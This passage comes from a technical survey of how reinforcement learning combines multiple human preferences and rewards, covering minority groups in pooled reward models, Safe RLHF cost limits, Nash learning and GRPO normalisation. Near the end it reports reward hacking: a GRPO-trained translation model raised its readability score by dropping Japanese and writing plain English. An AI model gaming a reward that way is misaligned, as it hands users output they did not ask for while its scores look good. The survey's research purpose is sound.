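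The test shows that one reward model can learn an unintended compromise between two sensible standards. Its hidden context was a difference in instructions, so it doesn't measure the effect of personal disagreement. The test was also limited to reward models, which nobody used to train a chatbot.

The distributions also helped to detect the mixture. In one version of the method, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. Some reward models learn an average and a spread for each answer, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that comparisons alone don't determine both. For instance, doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices the same. The paper proposes collecting two more labels per answer, each recording whether the answer's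 quality exceeds a set threshold.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents an "impossibility result" for RLHF with a single reward when groups of people have different preferences. The theorem gives a lower bound on the gap between what a group gets from the shared policy and what it would get from a policy trained for that group alone. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. The term "impossibility result" overstates the theorem, because when people want different answers to the same prompt, any shared policy will give somebody less than their own best policy would, whether it was trained with one reward or several.

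Their experiments show more about what happens to a minority. They had the language model GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with conflicting tastes, then varied each group's share of the training data. The last column of the table is the average of the two published accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
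|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1 in the training data, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. A developer who tested the model on the same mix of people would hardly notice, because overall accuracy is about the same as when the groups are equal in size.

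The language models trained on these rewards showed a similar pattern. For one pair of groups, GPT-4 judged that the model trained at 10 to 1 beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, which learns a reward for each group and improves the result for whichever group is worst off, won 57.5% and 60% of comparisons by the same two standards. The comparison used only 50 prompts. In a smaller test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the artificial comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The trained model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

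Two studies of simulated control tasks found that single reward models had trouble learning from multiple teachers or annotators. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of scripted teachers with opposing aims, such as a fast gait and a slow, energy-saving one. An agent that learned from one pooled reward model made no progress, and neither did one that maximised the average of two separately learned rewards. Agents with a separate reward model for each teacher did much better, partly because the scoring let each teacher pick the best of several policies, while the pooled agent had only one. *PrefMoE* (2026) kept the number of comparisons constant while increasing the number of annotators from 10 to 100. The single reward models it tested did worse as the group grew, but a model with several specialised parts was nearly unaffected.

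In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to study shared policies in general. They turned the ratings into one simulated choice per person, trained policies on those choices, and used other people's ratings to measure how well each policy served groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise and similar traits. For each policy, they recorded the distortion in the group it served worst.

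| Policy | Distortion in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| One policy for everyone, from Nash learning | 1.28 |
| One policy for everyone, from the researchers' own algorithm | 1.25 |
| All four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| Policy that depends on the person's groups | 1.08 |

Both policies trained for everyone received higher average ratings than serving coffee at random, but they made several groups worse off. The study didn't include a pooled reward model. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for the population's average, so the result shows that a method can do well by that measure and still fail particular groups. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because an earlier sample suggested some had unusual tastes, so the gap may be smaller for other groups.

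### Disagreement between people and within one person

A nurse may want a two-line answer during a shift and a full explanation when she is studying for an exam. Her two judgements seem to contradict each other if the reward model receives only the question. A single reward function can represent both, without compromising either, if the model is also told whether she is working or studying.

Two nurses may disagree about whether a chatbot should tell strangers the maximum dose of a drug. More information about the situation won't settle this, because they disagree about the same answer in the same situation. Giving the reward model each nurse's identity lets it predict her choice, but the chatbot still has to give the stranger one answer.

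In a pooled dataset, both cases appear as conflicting labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that the reward model responds to the conflict by moving the two answers' scores closer together, as it also does when two answers are nearly equal in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common attempt to fix this by giving each annotator a reliability score. That score is the same in every context, so it would label the nurse unreliable when she is only responding to two different needs.

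Several datasets now record who disagreed or why. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) took 100 random disagreements from each of two collections of human comparisons and sorted them by cause. People often differed over how long an answer should be and how to organise it. They also differed over creative requests, where the choice was a matter of taste, and over refusals, both whether the chatbot should have refused and which of two refusals was better. Earlier work had found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but this study found that individuals frequently disagree about length, so the average hides people who want short answers.

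Many disputes about length or format are about what each reader wants for themselves, so a model could give different users different answers. Disputes about refusing a dangerous request are often about what other people should receive, so giving each judge their preferred chatbot wouldn't resolve them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains feedback from 1,500 English-speaking participants, who came from 75 countries according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). It includes samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and focuses on subjects where values and cultures clash. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, whereas OpenAI had trained and screened InstructGPT's contractors. An anonymous identifier links each rating to a profile of the participant, so researchers can follow one person across several conversations.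 This helps them tell whether someone holds a firm minority view or is wavering.

*Hidden Consensus* cites a 2026 study by Ali and others, which found that the mix of annotators, the way their disagreements are handled and the rating scale can all change a trained model's behaviour. It also cites earlier research showing that taking the majority label can under-represent some social groups.

A dataset can also miss disagreement because of the answers it offers. If a language model writes two similar answers, people who would have preferred something different have no way to show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that existing ways of collecting comparisons could not teach models certain preferences, and introduces the Community Alignment dataset to address this. The paper treats representing different preferences as a step that comes before deciding which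 ones to serve, and doesn't recommend that models follow all of them.

### Arguments for one reward model

Defenders of a single reward model can point out that a company releasing one chatbot has to combine conflicting preferences somehow, because whatever the chatbot does will suit some people better than others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends separating different kinds of judgement during training, but accepts that somebody must still decide how much each should count. It replies to critics that a single reward already contains such weights, so every proposal faces this problem. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) adds that no voting rule has every desirable property.

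This answers the demand for a neutral method, but it doesn't justify choosing a rule without noticing. The right rule may depend on why developers consulted annotators. If annotators stand in for the developer's judgement, it makes sense to remove outliers and average the rest. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that the same procedure is inappropriate when annotators are supposed to speak for the public, because a minority's view is then part of what the developer wanted to learn.

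Averaging can also be fair, since an average of utilities on a common scale counts everyone equally. The alternatives have drawbacks too. Suppose one policy gives 99 people a utility of 0.9 and one person 0.3, while another gives all 100 people 0.31. A rule that protects the worst-off person chooses the second policy, so 99 people each lose 0.59 for one person to gain 0.01. Another alternative is to give more weight to strong feelings, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

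The argument from fairness is weaker if the same people lose repeatedly. Suppose people divide 70 to 30 on each of formality, detail and tone, and their views on the three are unrelated. A chatbot that follows the majority each time matches all three preferences for only 34% of people, and none for about 3%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* raises this problem in support of personal reward models.

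When people want different things for themselves, personalising can remove the conflict. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who prefer different answers, with each type valuing its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any shared policy gives users 0.5 on average, but choosing the answer by user type gives everyone 1.

When each person provides few comparisons, a personal reward model has to rely on other people's data too. Dividing people into groups doesn't remove the shortage, because 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations of memberships. The policy of Brodkey and colleagues also needs a user's group memberships as input whenever it answers, which may require collecting personal information. A chatbot that suits its user can still harm others, so a developer has to set limits for everyone, which again means deciding between people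 who disagree.

### Preferences as the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject the aim of giving people what they prefer, which pooled and personal reward models share. They argue that a preference between two answers leaves out the reasons behind it. If two people reject the same answer, one because it is cruel and the other because it is dull, a comparison records the same choice for both. They also doubt that a person's values always fit on one scale, and that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility.

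In their view, even a complete and consistent set of preferences would not establish which ones should be satisfied, because expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A user may consistently prefer flattery to an honest opinion, or want help harming a neighbour. Better statistics would represent these wishes more accurately but would not provide a reason to satisfy them.

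"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024) proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. We judge a doctor partly by professional rules about honesty and care, which can require telling patients things they would prefer not to hear. An AI assistant would have its own standards, and systems in other roles could have different ones. People's preferences would still matter as something the standards take into account.

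The proposal asks people to agree on an assistant's duties instead of on thousands of separate answers, which may be easier. But negotiators can disagree about duties too, and Arrow's theorem may apply to whatever procedure they use to settle their disagreements. Developers who want to train a system on the agreed standards with reinforcement learning must also turn them into a reward, which requires someone to decide, for example, how many points an honest but unkind answer gets.

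## 2022 to 2026: methods that keep several objectives apart

A developer who trains a system on one reward must decide before training how much weight to give honesty relative to kindness. Several types of methods postpone that decision or express it differently. Some train many policies and let people pick one. Others limit one objective while maximising another, rank objectives by priority, learn from comparisons without scoring answers, or keep several possible rewards. Most of these ideas predate 2022, but recent papers have applied them to language models or learned the objectives from people's choices.

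### One set of outcomes, two aims

Suppose every episode ends in one of the three outcomes from the earlier taxi example, scored for punctuality and comfort: A, the motorway (10, 0); B, the back road (4, 4); or C, the lake road (0, 10). No choice of weights gives B the highest weighted sum.

A designer who wants balance might care about the smaller of the two scores. That can mean the smaller score in each episode, or the smaller of the two averages over many episodes.

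| Aim | Always A | Always B | Always C | A and C equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with weights of 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Smaller score in each episode, averaged | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two average scores | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

If the aim applies to each episode, B is best because any mix of A and C gives 0. If it applies to the averages, an even mix of A and C gives 5, which is better than B.

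The per-episode aim is still the expected value of a scalar. The program can give zero reward until the episode ends and then give the smaller total as the reward. Ranking policies by expected reward then produces exactly the designer's ranking.

No expected scalar reward can reproduce the aim that applies to the averages. That aim ranks an even mix of A and C above always choosing A or always choosing C. But whatever rewards a designer gives to A and C, the expected reward of a mix is an average of the two, which can't exceed the larger one. A limit on an average conflicts with the independence axiom for the same reason.

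Researchers call the per-episode version the expected scalarised return and the version based on averages the scalarised expected return. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out that the first always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, and that the second is hard to optimise because sampled episodes typically give biased estimates. In the example, the smaller score in any single episode of the even mix is 0. If each score is first averaged over two episodes, the smaller average has an expected value of 2.5. With four episodes it is about 3.1, still below the true value of 5.

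### Maximising a function of the averages

Concave utility reinforcement learning covers aims such as maximizing the smaller average. A utility is concave if a mix of two policies never scores below the average of their separate scores. For example, the even mix of policies A and C scores 5, while the average of their separate scores is 0.

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, apply the utility to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Besides ordinary reward, this covers matching an expert's frequencies, visiting states as evenly as possible and penalising frequent visits to unsafe states. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

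1. It runs the current policy and estimates the transition probabilities and visit frequencies.
2. It calculates how much the utility would change if each state and action became slightly more frequent, and treats that number as a reward.
3. It estimates the value of each action under this reward, with a bonus for rarely visited parts of the environment.
4. It changes the policy to favour actions with higher values.

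Suppose a policy currently chooses A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, so average punctuality is 9 and average comfort is 1. Only an increase in the lower average raises the utility, so the reward for this round is the comfort score: 10 for C, 4 for B and 0 for A. The policy moves towards C. If C becomes more frequent than A, the reward switches to punctuality. The learner maximises a scalar reward in every round, but that reward depends on the current policy.

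Lin and colleagues prove that a version that collects new episodes in every round needs episodes in proportion to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best utility. A version that reuses old episodes needs 1/ε², apart from an extra error that depends on the type of policy, so halving ε takes four times as many episodes instead of 16. Both rates match known results for ordinary rewards in similar settings, so a concave utility need not make the data requirement grow faster.

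The proofs require a smooth utility and transition probabilities that are linear in known features. The smaller of the two averages has a kink where they are equal, so a designer would have to replace it with a smooth approximation. The designer also has to choose the utility, and another concave function could favour a different mix.

### Sets of policies for different weights

A designer who doesn't know the right weights can train policies for many sets of weights and let the user choose later. The simplest method is to run an ordinary algorithm once for each set of weights. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares two versions of this approach with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies in one run.

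One version used weighted sums and the other used Chebyshev scalarisation, which multiplies each objective's shortfall from an ideal value by a weight and picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are 5 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, so the rule selects B, as it does for any weight on punctuality between 0.375 and 0.625. Because the rule is nonlinear, Q-learning with it may fail to reach a Pareto-optimal policy.

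Pareto Q-learning stores only the Pareto-optimal value vectors for each state and action, so it would keep A, B and C.

The first test was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine loses a point per step and more distant treasures are worth more. The version Shah and Jeewa used has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, most of them in the same kind of position as B. They gave each scalarisation 11 weight settings, trained for 400,000 steps and averaged ten trials. They measured hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of all results, down to a chosen reference point, that at least one of the learned policies equals or beats on both objectives.

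| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| All ten solutions | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and farthest treasures, yet its hypervolume was just 3% below the maximum. It works as well as any other method unless the user wants a treasure in between, which requires a different method.

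The second test, Four-Room, has three objectives, one for each type of shape the agent can collect. The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. The results table lists 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev, while the text gives 14 and 11. On either count, most of the 64 weight settings produced a duplicate or nothing useful. Shah and Jeewa could not run Pareto Q-learning because it stores values for every state and action, and Four-Room has too many. They recommend methods that learn many policies in one run, but their evidence for such a method comes from one small environment.

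*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Lu and others that linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal point when returns are averaged and policies can be random. This is consistent with the example above, because B is not Pareto-optimal in that setting, where an even mix of A and C averages (5, 5). Equal weights can reach this mix, but they don't favor it over always choosing A or always choosing C, which have the same total.

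Chen and colleagues train one network that can follow any weighting of the objectives. The network learns to predict which states the agent will reach under many policies. To find a policy for a given reward, the program evaluates that reward on stored steps, summarises the result as a list of numbers and gives the list to the network. Training concentrates on lists that correspond to weighted sums of the known objectives.

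The paper compared MORL-FB with earlier methods on simulated robot tasks with two to five objectives, using 3 million steps and five random seeds per task. MORL-FB was best or close to best on every task. When training used only a few weight settings (each objective alone, and all objectives equally), its results fell slightly, while those of its two strongest competitors fell noticeably.

MORL-FB can also handle objectives added after training. Chen and colleagues trained it on a hopping robot with two objectives, then added rewards such as jump height, and it performed well without retraining. This partly addresses the concern that separate objectives don't prepare an agent for a new one. A designer must still be able to calculate the new reward from stored steps, and the agent must have explored the relevant behaviour.

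When the weights are known and fixed, a scalar agent is still the standard baseline. Chen and colleagues scaled their results so that an agent trained on a single scalar reward scored 100. A shared network has the advantage of covering many weights at once. Training a separate scalar agent for 3 million steps on each of the 500 settings in their evaluation would take 1.5 billion steps.

### Learning the objectives from comparisons

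The methods above assume that a program can calculate every objective. LEMUR, which Adikari and colleagues tested on teachers with opposing aims, instead learns the objectives from people's choices. The agent first explores without a reward to collect varied behaviour. Each teacher then compares pairs of clips, and LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's choices. Six policies learn at the same time, each from its own weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. They share their experience, and LEMUR recalculates the rewards of all stored steps whenever the reward models change.

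Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR, which uses separate reward models, with PbMORL, an earlier method that fits one vector reward to everyone's pooled choices. Both trained six policies, in four simulated environments with five random seeds. LEMUR had a clearly higher hypervolume only on a hopping robot, at 3.67 million against 2.27 million. In the other three environments the difference was within one standard deviation, and PbMORL had the higher average in two of them.

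Each extra teacher requires another reward model and more questions. In the cheetah task, each teacher normally answered 3,900 questions, though LEMUR learned adequate policies from 260. With three and four scripted teachers, it did nearly as well as an agent that received their true rewards. In a trial with human judges, two of the researchers each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes, and the resulting policy balanced fast and calm movement. Both knew the task and the method, so the trial doesn't show how well the procedure would work with outsiders.

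LEMUR needs data that identify which teacher answered each question. Drago and colleagues instead study a single expert who has several objectives in mind and may label two options as incomparable. Their model scores each of four possible labels and turns the scores into probabilities. The score for a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences between the options on each objective, while the score for "incomparable" depends on how much those differences vary across objectives.

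A differs from B by +6 on punctuality and −4 on comfort. With simple settings for the model's other parameters, the scores are 1 for preferring A, −1 for preferring B, 1 for "equally good" and 7.1 for "incomparable", so the model predicts "incomparable" more than 99% of the time. If A were (10, 9) instead, the differences would be +6 and +5, and the model would predict a clear preference for A 98% of the time.

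Drago and colleagues prove that adding the label "incomparable" makes training harder. Many learning problems have a convex loss, shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps reducing the loss reaches the best solution. With two or more objectives, no model that treats incomparability sensibly has a convex loss. Comparing A with C gives differences of (10, −10), and comparing C with A gives (−10, 10). The loss for "incomparable" should be low in both cases. If the loss were convex, it would also have to be low halfway between them, at (0, 0), where the right label is "equally good". Without a convex loss, training can stop at a solution that is not the best.

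Comparisons also don't fully identify the separate objectives. In this model, unlimited data always identify the sum of the expert's utilities. With two objectives, they also identify each objective, except for which is which and how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same labels. All of these sets have the same best policy for the equally weighted sum, but their best policies may differ for other trade-offs. A designer who wants to know what each objective measures would need extra information, such as answers to a separate question about each one.

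### Limits and Lagrange multipliers

A developer can set a limit on harm instead of weighting it against helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies this idea to language models. It trains a reward model on human comparisons of which answer is more helpful, and a cost model on separate comparisons of which is less harmful.

The cost model also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the model's loss pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below zero. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers for every prompt, whereas the zero point of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary.

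Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as

L(θ, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)]

Here θ is the language model's parameters, and r and c are the reward and cost of answer y to prompt x. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight given to cost relative to reward. The program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. At any moment, the language model learns from a single number, the reward minus λ times the cost.

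A weighted sum with the right fixed weight λ can do just as well as one whose weight is adjusted during training. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, each λ has one best policy, so a developer who already knew the final λ could hold it constant throughout training and aim for the same policy. Adjusting λ saves the search for that value and lets the developer set a limit without knowing what weight it implies.

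The limit applies to the average, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +9, the average is 0, which meets a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. In the taxi example, requiring an average comfort of at least 3 leads to choosing A on 70% of trips and C on 30%, with averages of 7 for punctuality and 3 for comfort. Requiring a comfort of at least 3 on every trip leads to choosing B.

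*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this kind of training lowered the cost scores of answers from Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured these scores with the same kind of fixed cost model that guided the training, so the result isn't independent evidence that people would find the answers safer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

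Later methods change the limit or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires the model to meet the constraint with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method makes the trade-off while the language model is producing an answer, so the model doesn't need retraining. All of these methods still require someone to choose the limit and decide which answers count as unsafe.

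### Priorities with thresholds

Learned estimates almost never tie, so a dictionary ordering rarely uses any objective after the first. A threshold creates ties by treating every score above it as equally good. If comfort comes first with a threshold of 3, B and C tie, and B wins because it is more punctual. With a threshold of 5, only C qualifies.

An agent needs a separate value estimate for each objective, and if the threshold applies to a whole episode, the agent must also track the running total. The choice of threshold can abruptly change which outcome ranks higher. With a threshold of 3, an outcome with a comfort of 2.9, however punctual, ranks below B. Such a strict cutoff may be right for a risk to pedestrians, but it is harder to defend for comfort.

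Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, propose a similar order for ethical decisions. A filter first removes any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A second component then chooses, depending on the situation, between a policy trained for stable good habits and one trained for the best overall outcome. The framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments. They also ask whether such an agent could be built without eventually reducing its ethical guidance to one scalar, and suggest that if not, this might be a structural limit of standard reinforcement learning.

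### Preferences solved as a game

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work on learning from comparisons shares the reward model's inability to represent cyclic preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer, without having to score either one.

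Suppose people's choices between three answers form a cycle:

| Pair | Share choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| X against Y | 80% |
| Y against Z | 70% |
| Z against X | 60% |

X has the best average win rate, 60%, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks it first. But a chatbot that always gives X loses 60% of comparisons with one that always gives Z, and every other fixed answer also loses to some alternative.

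Nash learning treats the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that people prefer. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can gain by changing alone, both choose X a third of the time, Y a sixth of the time and Z half the time. Against this mix, X wins half of its comparisons, because it beats Y 80% of the time and Z only 40% of the time, but meets Z three times as often. Y and Z also win half of theirs. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such a mix exists even when preferences are cyclic and no single answer beats all the others.

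One way to find the equilibrium is to train a policy against itself. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes a method whose solution is an equal mixture of every policy produced during training, which would mean keeping many copies of a language model. In another method, Nash-MD, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference model, and the final policy approaches the equilibrium without being mixed with earlier ones. Against a fixed opponent, each answer has a win rate, a scalar that the learner can maximise. The win rates change when the opponent changes, so no answer has a permanent score.

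Comparing answers takes more computation than scoring them individually. Scoring eight answers with a reward model takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair with a preference model takes 28. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) still extends the approach beyond text to diffusion models, which generate data such as images by gradually removing noise.

The game between policies in Nash learning also combines people's preferences. It counts how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank it last, the equilibrium is always to give A, whereas a Bradley-Terry model chooses B. Nash learning also doesn't keep the objectives behind people's choices, so a developer can't later ask for a safer or more helpful version without new comparisons.

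### A distribution over rewards

When a prompt is ambiguous or people disagree, a developer can keep several reward functions and give each a probability. ROSA, a method by GX-Chen and colleagues, draws several answers from the policy, scores the whole set by its best answer under each reward function, and then averages those best scores across the reward functions. Averaging the reward functions themselves would produce a single scalar reward again.

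Suppose the reward in the taxi example is equally likely to be punctuality or comfort, and the program draws two outcomes. A policy that always gives A scores 5, and one that always gives B scores 4. An even mix of A and C has a 75% chance of producing at least one outcome that suits the reward, so it scores 7.5. The best policy under this objective is random because varied outcomes are more likely to include a good one.

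GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this on two contradictory rewards. One favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured numbers with the opposite parity. Ordinary policy-gradient training learned nothing, because the rewards cancelled out. ROSA learned to produce both kinds of answer, each about half the time.

In a second test, each of four rewards was given only for correct answers to a mathematics problem within a different range of lengths. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was as accurate overall as ordinary training, which mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. In a third test, eight automated judges graded each answer, but only six, three or one of them used the correct solution to do so, and the learner wasn't told which. ROSA did better than ordinary training and two methods that penalised disagreement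 between judges.

These tests often counted a success if any of several answers was right. This measure suits a researcher who can check many candidate proofs, but a person who receives only one answer benefits less from variety. A single outcome drawn from the even mix of A and C has an expected score of 5, which is no better than always choosing A.

The developer still has to choose the reward probabilities and the number of answers per set, and both affect the result. Suppose 80% of users want a short answer, 20% want a long one, and neither group values the other's answer. GX-Chen and colleagues prove a formula under which the best policy gives the short answer 80% of the time if the set has two answers, but only 67% of the time if it has three. As the set grows, the share approaches 50%, so a larger set makes the policy give the minority's answer more often.

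### Rewards conditioned on the person

A reward model can also take a description of the user as an input. Adikari and colleagues describe variational preference learning as a way to personalise behaviour. The program infers a list of numbers for each user from a few of that user's choices, and the reward depends on both the answer and those numbers.

Suppose half of all users prefer short answers and choose them 90% of the time, while the other half choose them 10% of the time. A new user who chooses the short answer once has a 90% chance of belonging to the first group. After two such choices, the chance is almost 99%. Real users differ in many more ways, so the program may need more choices, and its data must show which choices came from the same person.

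Once the program has inferred a user's preferences, training or selection uses an ordinary scalar reward for that user. This keeps different users' preferences separate, but it may still combine each user's objectives into one number. It also does not settle conflicts over an action that affects several people. LEMUR offers several compromises for such conflicts.

### Computation, evaluation and the final choice

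A grid of weights quickly becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. With steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 settings, and five require 1,001. A single network like MORL-FB's avoids this grid, but it still has to learn good behaviour for every setting.

Researchers also need a way to compare sets of policies, and the usual measures contain choices of their own. Hypervolume depends on the reference point. For the set of A, B and C, removing B has the following effect:

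| Reference point | Hypervolume with B | Hypervolume without B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| (−1, −1) | 37 | 21 | 43% |
| (−10, −10) | 316 | 300 | 5% |

Chen and colleagues also measured the average weighted return over randomly drawn weights. B adds nothing to this average, because no weights select it. A researcher who uses this measure assumes that users trade off objectives at constant rates.

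The last obstacle is choosing which policy to use. Ghasemi and Crowley call this choice "fundamentally underdetermined" when moral objectives have no common scale. Training a set of policies still gives the decision-maker better information. The taxi company can see how much time a gentler driving style adds and how many near-collisions it prevents before deciding how to weigh one against the other. A company that already knows its priorities and doesn't expect them to change could train one policy on a weighted sum with less work.

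Better information may not lead several people to agree. LEMUR's teachers may each pick a different policy, but a single robot can follow only one at a time, so somebody has to decide which teacher's choice it follows, or how often it follows each one.

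## 2024 to 2026: how language-model training tools combine many rewards into one

A developer who trains a language model on mathematics problems may want answers that are correct, follow a set format and stay short. A program can check each of these separately, so the developer starts with several rewards. Most training tools still combine these rewards into a single advantage for each answer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that the order of the steps in this calculation can change what the model learns.

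### GRPO with one reward

Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 with a mathematics model, DeepSeekMath. If answer i in the group written for a prompt earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose four answers to a problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, because only the first is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the first answer more probable and every token in the others less probable. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

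Because the group's average serves as the baseline, GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict each prompt's score, as PPO does.

When there are several rewards, developers usually calculate their weighted sum for each answer, then apply the same formula to the sums as for a single reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calls this "a standard approach".

### When meeting one criterion counts as much as meeting two

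In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA identify a problem with adding rewards before normalising them. They consider two answers to the same prompt, each graded 0 or 1 on two criteria. The table shows the advantages of the worse and the better answer under three methods. Their own method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding. The table leaves out GDPO's final rescaling step.

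| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Under GRPO, an answer that meets both criteria gets the same advantage over a complete failure as an answer that meets only one.

This happens only between groups. Within a group, a higher total always gets a higher advantage. For example, three answers with totals of 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1, 0 and +1. A single reward that could be 0, 1 or 2 would have the same problem between groups. A scalar reward can represent the difference between 1 and 2, and that difference disappears only when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the normalisation is the cause.

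Adding the rewards also hides which criterion an answer met. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both total 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that many different reward vectors lead to the same GRPO advantages because only their totals matter. Giving two answers the same total does no harm if the developer values them equally, but with the wrong weights, training rewards a good answer and a bad one equally.

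### Rewards that vary more count for more

Equal weights don't give rewards equal influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation is

correlation = (standard deviation of the reward) / (standard deviation of the total)

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so the model learns mostly from the second.

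MO-GRPO addresses this by subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the rewards. When two rewards are uncorrelated, the resulting advantage has a correlation of 0.71 with each.

They tested the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more between translations. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, compared the translations with those of the starting model, and its judgements were not used in training.

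| Training method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO-trained model made its translations more readable by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its translations was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

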